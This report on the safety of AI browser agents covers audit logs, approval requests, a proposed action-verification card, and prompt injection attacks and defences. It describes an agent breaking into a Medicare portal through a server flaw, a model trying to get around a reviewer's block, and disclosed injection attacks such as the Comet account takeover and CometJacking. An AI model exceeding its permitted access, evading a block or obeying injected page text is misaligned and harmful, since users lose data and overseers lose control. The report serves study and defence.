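A model's summary of its own work can repeat its mistakes, as the pizza log did. Screenshots and a list of the pages visited are better evidence because the harness records them directly. ChatGPT agent kept both until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser.

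Recordings can fail too. When OpenAI launched the cloud browser, it warned that the final screenshot was sometimes blank even when the task had succeeded, and told users to check the linked source or result before trying again. For a booking, the restaurant's confirmation is better proof than the agent's log.

Employers need records that cover many people's tasks. OpenAI's compliance logs for ChatGPT agent included conversations but not individual actions, so an investigator could have read what an employee asked for and what the agent reported, but not what it clicked on its virtual computer. OpenAI says the equivalent logs for ChatGPT Work cover both. For workspace agents, the logs include each agent's configuration, updates and runs, and an administrator can suspend an agent that misbehaves.

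### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, which was not available to customers, was running on live websites during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Evidently nobody was watching it work, since OpenAI found the breach only when it later reviewed its records.

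Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern time on 19 June.

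The agent had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

The discovery and the warning both came late:

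- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had documented it, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff found the email during a daily check of that inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
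- The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The records made it possible to reconstruct the agent's actions, but they did not alert anyone at the time. Faster review could have shortened the first delay, but not the 29 days that followed, because OpenAI had already written up the incident.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September for the access and for how it handled the response. The Australian government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider making AI companies report such incidents within a fixed time.

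## Do approval requests prevent harmful actions?

Approval requests prevent some harmful actions, but probably far fewer than developers' confirmation rates suggest, because people often approve dangerous actions when asked. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, its models asked for approval before at least 98 per cent of payments and high-stakes messages, and about 93 per cent of the time in a more general test. But in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 86 per cent of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

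An approval request stops a wrong action only if five conditions hold:

1. The agent asks before it acts.
2. The request describes the action truthfully.
3. The user understands the request well enough to see what is wrong.
4. The user refuses.
5. The software does what the user decided, and carries out no action except one the user approved.

If any of the five conditions fails, the harmful action goes through. Even if each condition held in 90 per cent of the cases where the earlier ones had held, the request would stop the action only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

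### Does the agent ask?

OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that required it, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report published at the launch. The test had 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action. Six months later, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a rate of 91 per cent for Operator's successor. OpenAI considered that figure an underestimate because the test had wrongly marked many correct runs as failures. For payments, high-stakes messages and changes to document permissions, the rate was 99.9 or 100 per cent.

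The rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are similar:

| Model | Payments | High-stakes messages | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

A rate of 98 per cent for payments means that the model didn't ask for approval in about one in fifty test cases. OpenAI chose the cases, so the figure doesn't measure how likely an ordinary payment is to go through without a request. The rates also don't count unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent even though it would be unusable.

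Approval requests matter because early agents made mistakes that were hard to undo. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent, but did not explain the calculation. The figure is very close to the 92 per cent rate at which Operator asked for confirmation, so OpenAI may have assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked about, which would be very optimistic.

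In a later test, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI compared the same models with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop for the user's approval. ChatGPT uses this policy by default. The agents worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project software. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy, but every task could be done safely.

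| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths and Astra's by just over a third, but it did not reduce Astra's data leaks. Astra without the policy made slightly fewer unauthorised transactions than Sol with it, so a more careful model can achieve about as much as the policy. The test tasks were deliberately difficult, and users should expect much lower rates of these failures. OpenAI doesn't report how anyone answered the approval requests, so the results show that the models acted without permission less often,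 but not that users refused anything.

### What the request tells the user

OpenAI's report on Operator includes two sample approval requests. In one, the agent has drafted an email asking for a password reset, names the recipient and asks whether to send it. In the other, it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them. The second request leaves out the number of emails, which the user would need if the label held more than they remembered.

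Approval requests usually take their wording from the model or from labels on the page, according to Irshad and colleagues. If the model makes a mistake, the request can describe the action incorrectly. The agent that recorded three items in a basket that held two would probably have asked for approval to buy three. Page content can also mislead the agent about when to ask for approval or what to tell the user.

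Even an accurate request may not reveal the mistake. If Operator had asked "Shall I add the medication reminder?", the question wouldn't have helped the user catch the wrong date. The user has to see the date in the request and remember the right one, as with the 7.00 table at Lina's. People often miss such mismatches. In He and colleagues' simulated trip to Japan, more than three quarters of the trips went wrong even when people could check each action.

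### How people answer

People stop reading warnings they see too often, an effect psychologists call habituation. Irshad and colleagues summarise decades of research showing that security warnings fail when people are used to them, don't understand them or are misled about the decision. Clear, specific and accurate warnings work better.

The older research was about people's own risky browsing, where the person who saw a warning knew why they wanted to visit the website. Someone who approves an agent's action from a phone may know only what is in the request.

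The most detailed recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which it calls "approval fatigue".

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of requests, as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, and a user who approved 97 per cent of them might have been right every time. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude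 proposed, so they don't accept everything. But users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, whereas to judge a command they have to spot a danger.

Many users had also stopped the requests from appearing. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Asking too often can therefore undermine the first condition as well as the fourth, because users can turn the requests off.

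Anthropic tested directly whether people refuse a harmful action. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

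The fall is consistent with habituation, but habituation explains only part of the problem. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the command, so reducing the number of requests would not have been enough. Some testers may not have read or understood the command. Others may have cared less because the project wasn't theirs and the environment existed only for the study. Each session contained only one planted command, so the early and late results come from different testers, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the research company placed the command at random.

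Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. But it reported evidence from real use too. Among sessions with manual approval that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm, such as deleting records from a live company database, that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the severity. Flagged sessions are unusual, so the figure can't be applied to all sessions, but it shows that people approve harmful actions outside experiments.

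### From programming to browsing

The percentages from Claude Code shouldn't be applied directly to agentic browsers. A programmer may receive dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day, while someone using an agent to book a table may receive only a few. A restaurant, a time and a fee are also much easier to understand than a command. These differences should help browser users give better answers.

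Programmers have other advantages over browser users. They usually know the project they are working on, and their mistakes are often easier to reverse. A browser user may answer an approval request hours after giving the agent the task.

Tang and colleagues' study of dark patterns offers some evidence from browsing. When Operator stopped to ask, people avoided the dark patterns more often than Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The people in the study were still far from reliable, even though they could abandon a task without penalty.

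Browser agents can also get users into the habit of approving requests. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before opening each new website, so a user comparing hotels may approve several harmless visits before being asked to approve a payment. If every request looks alike, the user may approve the payment out of habit. Anthropic's results make this plausible, but they don't show how quickly the habit would form with an agent that asks only a few times a day.

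### The Verifiable Action Card

In September 2026, Irshad and colleagues proposed basing approval requests on the form an agent is about to submit, rather than on the model's description of its action. Before submission, ordinary code in the browser reads the form and creates a Verifiable Action Card showing the type of action, the website that will receive the form, the recipient, the amount and any file to be uploaded.

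The code also compares these details with the user's original instruction. It marks the action as high-risk if the user never named the outside recipient or the amount, or if the task didn't call for submitting anything. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter it, and "Deny" is the most prominent button. When the recipient and amount both come from the user, the browser shows a simpler request that the user can approve with one tap.

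Approval covers the contents of an action, such as a $20 payment to Alice, and not just the click that submits it. The software records the approved recipient and amount, then checks them again as the form leaves the browser. If either has changed, it cancels the submission and shows a new approval card.

The agent also has to accept a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, after an automated reviewer blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5 per cent of runs, usually by attempting a very similar action, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it.

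Irshad and colleagues built the card into a working browser and tested it on 24 invented tasks, 13 with an attack and 11 legitimate. They ran 293 trials with five AI models, using a fixed rule in place of a user. The rule rejected ordinary requests only if the description included an alarming action not mentioned in the task, but when the card was used, it rejected everything marked as high-risk.

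| | No request | Ordinary request | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 78% | 72% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 80% | 77% | 78% |
| Requests per legitimate task | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The ordinary request prevented very little because its description seldom gave the simulated user a reason to refuse. When the card was used, the warnings and the final check together stopped every attack. But the simulated user always obeyed the warnings, so this result doesn't predict how many attacks real people would stop. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that only a study with people can measure that. If people ignored the card as often as Anthropic's testers ignored dangerous commands, many attacks would succeed.

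The legitimate tasks were also easy for the card to recognise, because they either had no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount that the user had supplied. Real shoppers often learn the total only at the checkout, after the site has added delivery and tax. The published rules would mark that total as high-risk because the user never supplied it. If ordinary purchases regularly set off the warning, people would probably get used to it.

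At Lina's, the card could have the same trouble with the no-show fee. It would also miss the mistake that matters to the user, because it doesn't read the date and time. Developers could add them, but they would need to decide which details belong on the card for each kind of task.

The study and the card have other limits. Two of the models account for 248 of the trials, and the same team designed both the attacks and the defence. The card also takes effect only when the agent submits something, so it can't correct a misleading summary or recover personal details that a page captured as the agent typed them.

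### The cost of each catch

A hypothetical example shows how the share of actions that trigger a request interacts with how people answer. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 consequential actions, of which 20 are wrong. The system pauses for approval on 90 per cent of the right actions and the same share of the wrong ones, and the user refuses half of the wrong ones they see.

- The user receives 900 requests, 882 for right actions and 18 for wrong ones.
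- They refuse 9 of the 18 wrong actions and approve the other 9.
- The system never asks about the remaining 2, so 11 wrong actions go through.
- Each wrong action that the user stops costs 100 requests (900 ÷ 9).

If the user spends ten seconds on each request, catching one mistake takes about 17 minutes. That would be worthwhile to stop a large payment to the wrong person, but perhaps not to prevent a mistyped calendar entry.

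Changing how often the system pauses shows the trade-off. The last column gives the share of wrong actions the user would have to refuse in order to stop the same 9.

| Actions that trigger a request | Requests | Wrong actions shown | Refusals needed to stop 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 90% |
| 75% | 750 | 15 | 60% |
| 90% | 900 | 18 | 50% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 45% |

Asking about every action adds 100 requests and shows the user two more wrong actions. If the user still refuses half of the wrong actions, they stop 10 instead of 9. But if the extra requests make them less attentive and they refuse only 40 per cent, they stop 8, one fewer than without the extra requests.

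This calculation assumes that the system can't tell right actions from wrong ones. If it still asked for approval for 90 per cent of the wrong actions but only 20 per cent of the right ones, the user would receive 214 requests. Refusing half of the requests for wrong actions would stop the same 9 wrong actions, or one for about every 24 requests. The Verifiable Action Card is designed to be similarly selective, showing its prominent warning only for actions that don't match the user's instruction.

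As agents become more reliable, users have to review more requests for each wrong action they stop. If only 5 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, the original system would still send 900 requests, and the user would stop just over two wrong actions on average, or about one for every 400 requests. Fewer wrong actions would get through overall. But the user would see only one wrong action in about every 200 requests, and Anthropic's testers had become much less likely to refuse after only 50.

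## How can a web page turn an agent against its user?

A web page can turn an agent against its user because the model receives the page's text and the user's request as one stream of input, while the browser holds the user's logged-in sessions. In sandboxed tests from October 2026, injected instructions copied unaltered from real websites achieved the attacker's goal in at most 4 per cent of tasks. When attackers could revise the instructions up to 64 times, the rate rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65 per cent against GPT-5.5. Injections are still rare on the public web, and most try to disrupt or turn away AI systems rather than steal from their users.

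### Instructions in a product review

Suppose, as Villa and Tan do in *Prismata* (2026), that a shopper asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from an online shop. The agent has to read the reviews. One of them contains a passage addressed to AI agents, telling them to reply with the shopper's card details. A person would find the passage odd and move on, but the agent handles it like this:

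1. The harness converts the product page to text, including the reviews.
2. It sends the model a single sequence containing the developer's instructions, the shopper's request and the page.
3. The model chooses its next action from the whole sequence. The harness can label the page as untrusted, but the label is only more text, and the model may not act on it.
4. If the model follows the passage, it returns an ordinary action, such as typing in the reply box. The harness performs it in the shopper's logged-in session, and the shop receives what looks like a customer's reply.

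*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to the second step, because no reliable mechanism keeps instructions and data apart once they share one context. Shops already remove malicious code from reviews, but Iqbal points out that this doesn't help here because the passage consists of plain sentences.

Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The reviewer can post text but can't open the shopper's account, as the agent can. Browsers add to the problem by accepting the agent's clicks as the user's. For example, they wait for a click before letting a site open a pop-up, and they show the site's address so that the user can check it. Iqbal argues that these protections assume that a person performs each action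 and sees each page.

The shop can't easily vouch for everything on its pages either. Iqbal cites research showing that 92 per cent of web pages include third-party content and that the median site among the thousand most popular draws on 66 third parties.

A fake review that only praises one bow tie could also mislead the agent. Villa and Tan treat this as review fraud, an older problem, because the shopper asked the agent to choose between products.

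Models often follow injections they can recognise. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models classify pages as safe or attacked and, separately, carry out a user's task on the same pages. In about three quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the injection on about 20 per cent of the pages, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.5.

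### Disclosed attacks on real products

On 20 August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* how a Reddit comment could let an attacker take over a user's Perplexity account. Both work for Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet. The comment contained instructions for Comet's assistant behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until the reader clicks on it. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the assistant, with no further input from the user, looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment.

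Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later version seemed to work on 13 August, yet after publication Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

Two months later, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet also followed instructions written in faint blue on a yellow background when a user took a screenshot and asked about it. Another browser, Fellou, followed visible instructions on a page when the user had only told it to open that page.

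In an attack called CometJacking, LayerX, a browser security company, put the instructions in the address of a link, so the attack needed no malicious page. When a user clicked the link, Comet's assistant collected emails and calendar entries it could access, encoded them so that Perplexity's check on outgoing data didn't recognise them, and sent them to LayerX's server. LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 27 August 2025, but Perplexity saw no security problem and marked the report "Not Applicable". The attack became widely known in early October through coverage such as The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025).

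In LayerX's "BioShocking" research, published on 29 June 2026, a user asks an agent to win a puzzle on a web page, and the puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent has accepted that normal rules don't apply, the last step is to copy login credentials from the user's code repository. According to LayerX, all six agents it tested copied the credentials, which were fakes in a test file: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Chrome extension.

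LayerX lists OpenAI's product as fixed, Anthropic's patch as failed and Perplexity's case as "Closed / ignored". The other three companies did not respond. LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the versions it tested are older than the publication date suggests. OpenAI has since shut down Atlas. LayerX sells protection against such attacks, and it doesn't say how many attempts each attack took.

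An injection may also help an attacker exploit ordinary software flaws. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could use the agent to reach a flaw that Chrome has already fixed.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

Early tests found that attacks often succeeded against undefended agents. In WASP, a 2025 benchmark, agents began to follow planted instructions in 16 to 86 per cent of cases, though they completed the attacker's goal much less often. Syros and colleagues note that the researchers wrote the instructions themselves and chose by hand which pages to put them on and where.

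Syros and colleagues built MUZZLE, a system that automates those choices. It records an agent doing a normal task, ranks parts of the page by how much they influence the agent, plants text in the most influential ones and rewrites the text after each failure. It found 44 distinct attacks on four web applications, including three in which text in one application led the agent to do harm in another. This count doesn't show how often the attacks succeed.

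An attacker can also trick an agent without giving it new instructions. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with fraudsters' methods, such as a customer survey that asks for a bank card number to enter a prize draw. Five open-source agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, fell for such tricks 67.5 per cent of the time on average. The rate exceeded 80 per cent for some methods, such as imitating a trusted organisation.

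Two later papers tested undefended agents as a baseline for a new defence. Villa and Tan's attacks succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time in WebArena and cut the share of users' tasks that the agent finished from 29.9 to 4.5 per cent. On 1,091 saved copies of real web pages, 73.1 per cent of Iqbal's attacks got through the planning stage of a conventional agent. Both teams wrote the attacks themselves, so these figures don't show the risk on an average page.

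Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe++ has the most useful results for recent models. It tested seven models on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, using injections from real websites placed in rewritten versions of the pages. If the original injection failed, other AI models studied the agent's run and revised the text, for up to 64 attempts in all. Some injections were meant only to change the agent's answer, while others were meant to make the agent change something in an application, such as a file or message.

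| Model | Original text | After revision | Revised, to change an answer | Revised, to change an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
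| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Sonnet 5's 2.1 per cent is much lower than the 20 per cent of pages on which it had flagged an injection but still followed it. This is probably because the earlier test counted any answer or action that followed the planted text, while this one counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's full goal.

The revised rates give the share of tasks in which at least one attempt worked, so they overstate the chance that a single attempt will work. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 1.6 per cent per attempt would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts (1 − 0.984⁶⁴). A real attacker usually can't reset a stranger's browser and retry. They could test attacks on their own copy of the product and publish only the version that worked, but these results don't show how well that text would work on other people's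 agents.

The test also used models in a sandbox, without the extra safeguards that developers build into their products. The revised attacks didn't target GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, which Chen and colleagues included only in other parts of the study.

Other tests from October 2026 include newer models, but their agents call software tools instead of operating a browser. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), injections with a fixed aim succeeded at the first attempt in 0.8 per cent of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7 per cent against Claude Opus 5. Injections that asked for a wrong result close to the user's own task succeeded in 13.7 and 3.4 per cent of cases. Within three attempts, the rates for these injections rose to 32.4 and 7.5 per cent. An attacker may therefore have better odds of getting a slightly wrong result than something obviously unrelated to the task.

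An agent can resist an attack and still serve its user badly. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6 per cent of runs on average across older and newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than most, at 8.4 per cent, but its success on the users' own tasks fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent when an injection was present.

### How common injections are on live websites

Khodayari and colleagues have the best count of injections on web pages. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

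Few of these injections threaten an agent's user. After adding results from two services that scan internet servers, the researchers sorted 15,387 injections by purpose. The largest group was meant to make AI systems produce nonsense. Thousands of others were instructions not to reuse the site's content or attempts to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were requests for secrets or for the system's hidden instructions.

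Attacks in product reviews also seem rare on public pages. Site operators had written about 81 per cent of the injections found in Common Crawl, while comments and other user posts accounted for under 2 per cent. However, a search for known phrases misses new wording. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, where an agent with access to the user's accounts is likely to work.

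Google's security team searched the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to improve a site's search ranking and a few mostly crude attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase may represent only a small number of pages.

Some live pages target users' money. In March, Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described pages that tried to make an agent buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. It also described a scam advertisement containing 24 injection attempts aimed at the AI systems that approve advertisements, though it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked. Of the injections it detected, 6.2 per cent were meant to trigger unauthorised payments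 and 28.6 per cent to produce irrelevant output. Unit 42 gives no figure for how common injections are overall.

Chen and colleagues started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, rather than from web archives, which don't show which pages agents visit. Filters had already marked about 1.09 million of these pages as suspicious, and a vote among three AI models confirmed injections on 58,036. The paper doesn't give the total number of pages read, so the rate is unknown, but the count shows that agents in everyday use do come across injections.

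### Exposure in view and in the background

The page's text reaches the model whether or not anyone is watching. Running the agent in view can help only if the user notices the text or its effect in time, and the text is often hidden. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70 per cent of injections in parts of a page's data that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments and the headers a server sends with the page.

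Many agents would miss those injections too, because screenshots and accessibility trees don't normally include headers or comments. The greater danger is text that the agent receives but the user can barely see, such as Brave's faint blue lettering. Users can also overlook visible text, which made up 37.8 per cent of Unit 42's detections. Two of Unit 42's examples were in page footers, where few people look.

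A user who is watching the agent is more likely to notice an odd detour. In Brave's demonstration, Comet went from Reddit to an account page and then to Gmail, and an attentive user might have found this strange enough to stop it. But the user may have very little time to step in. In a test Iqbal describes, researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking. Tang and colleagues also found, in a study of dark patterns, that people overseeing an agent tend to follow its path and ignore the rest of the page. Nobody was watching the agents in the attack tests by Chen, Syros and Wu and their colleagues, so the results can't show how many attacks a person would stop.

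An attack that only changes the agent's answer may cause no detour. In BrowseSafe++, these attacks succeeded more often against every model than attacks that changed an application, and five times as often against Sonnet 5. Watching the agent is therefore probably least helpful against the most successful attacks. Trail of Bits likewise found that an injection can plant false information in an agent's chat history without the user noticing, which could affect later decisions.

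Background agents will probably encounter more injections because they can read more pages. At a rate of one injected page in 124,000, a hypothetical errand involving 20 pages has about a 0.016 per cent chance of including an injection, while a hypothetical unattended agent that reads 2,000 pages a month has about a 1.6 per cent chance each month. The risk could be much higher in an inbox or a forum, where strangers can write to the agent directly. If a task starts whenever an email arrives, the attacker can also choose when the agent reads the message.

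The later an attack is discovered, the more harm it can do. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) reviews research showing that planted text can enter an agent's memory and influence its later tasks. A recurring task could then repeat the damage on every run until someone checked the results. This is a reasonable inference from how memory works, but the experiments in the review don't compare watched agents with unattended ones.

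The harm also depends on which accounts the agent can reach. An attacker could steal much less through a background agent whose cloud browser is signed in to a single shop than through an extension working in view in someone's everyday browser.

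## What protects the user when nobody is watching?

Training, limits on sites and data, automated reviewers and restricted accounts can all protect a user who isn't watching. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack across 129 browser scenarios, and in another test a research defence called Prismata cut the attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent. But no safeguard blocks everything, and several leave doubtful cases for the user to decide, which can stall a background task for hours.

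### Training the model and screening pages

Developers use known attacks to train models to ignore instructions in web pages. Many also run a classifier, a separate model that checks each page for injected instructions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google does both. Chrome's classifier runs while the main model plans its next step, and it can block an action that it attributes to an attack in the page.

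Anthropic has published the most figures on how well this works, starting with the original test of Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome). One attack in that test was an email telling Claude to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene".

| Model or product | Test | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Off | 23.6% |
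| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Browser, with an attacker that adapts | On | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen control, one attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Screen control, by the 200th attempt | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 129 browser environments | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |

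The first figure comes from *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The second comes from OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarised Anthropic's results. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The last figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

These rates don't form a single trend, because the attacks, the safeguards and the counting methods changed. In the Opus 4.8 test, professional attackers had ten attempts in each environment. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic counted both the share of all attempts that worked and the share of environments where at least one attempt worked. If one of the ten attempts worked in every environment, the first rate would be 10 per cent and the second 100 per cent.

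The result for Opus 5 is an advance, and Anthropic lists resistance to injections among the model's largest gains in agent safety. But 129 scenarios can't show that attacks never succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a test this size would record no successes about one time in twenty even if the true success rate were 2.3 per cent. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so these figures don't cover all its current models.

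Google's accounts of Chrome's defences contain no attack rates. BrowseSafe++ tested OpenAI's and Google's models without the safeguards of a finished product, so those results can't be compared with Anthropic's figure of zero.

### Why one per cent is not negligible

If an attacker's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63 per cent chance in 100.

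Real attempts aren't fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. The formula gives a similar figure for ten attempts, 38 per cent, but a much higher one for 100, 99 per cent. Evidently, repeated attacks kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded early in others.

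An attacker can target many users with a single planted comment. If 5,000 agents read it and it works 1 per cent of the time, it will compromise about 50 of them. Recurring tasks also give an attacker repeated chances against the same user, since an agent may read the same injected page on every run.

### What classifiers miss and what they interrupt

Wang and colleagues tested five classifiers on pages resembling X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. For each site they used 100 pages with injections and 100 clean pages from the real web. The ranges below cover the five sites.

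| Classifier | Injected pages missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | 0–1% | 6–44% |
| WARD | 0–2% | 26–47% |
| PromptArmor | 0–18% | 12–44% |
| BrowseSafe | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| DataSentinel | 27–100% | 0–85% |

The classifiers that caught nearly every attack also flagged many harmless pages. Even at WebSentinel's best false-alarm rate, 6 per cent, a task that visits 20 harmless pages would have about a 71 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. A user watching the agent could dismiss the alarm in seconds, but an unattended agent would have to stop, skip the page or ignore the warning.

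These are research classifiers, and most of the injected pages were synthetic, so the rates don't apply directly to Chrome or Claude. But they do show why a developer can't simply make a classifier stricter. Injections are rare on the public web, so nearly all of a strict classifier's alarms would be false.

### Following data from one site to another

Training and classifiers are meant to stop the model from obeying an attack. Limits on data can help even after the model has obeyed one. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, from June 2026, tests such a limit.

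Wang and colleagues first measured how often agents carry private data to another site. They had an AI model build ten kinds of private page, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five kinds of page where the data could leak, such as a Reddit thread or a Google Form. An agent did an ordinary task on a private page, then visited a page with an injected instruction asking for the data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data requested.

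In tests with attacks that the researchers wrote by hand, ChatGPT Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs and Comet, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 92 of 150. Attacks that led to a form were the most dangerous. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 such runs, perhaps because a request for personal details looks normal in a form.

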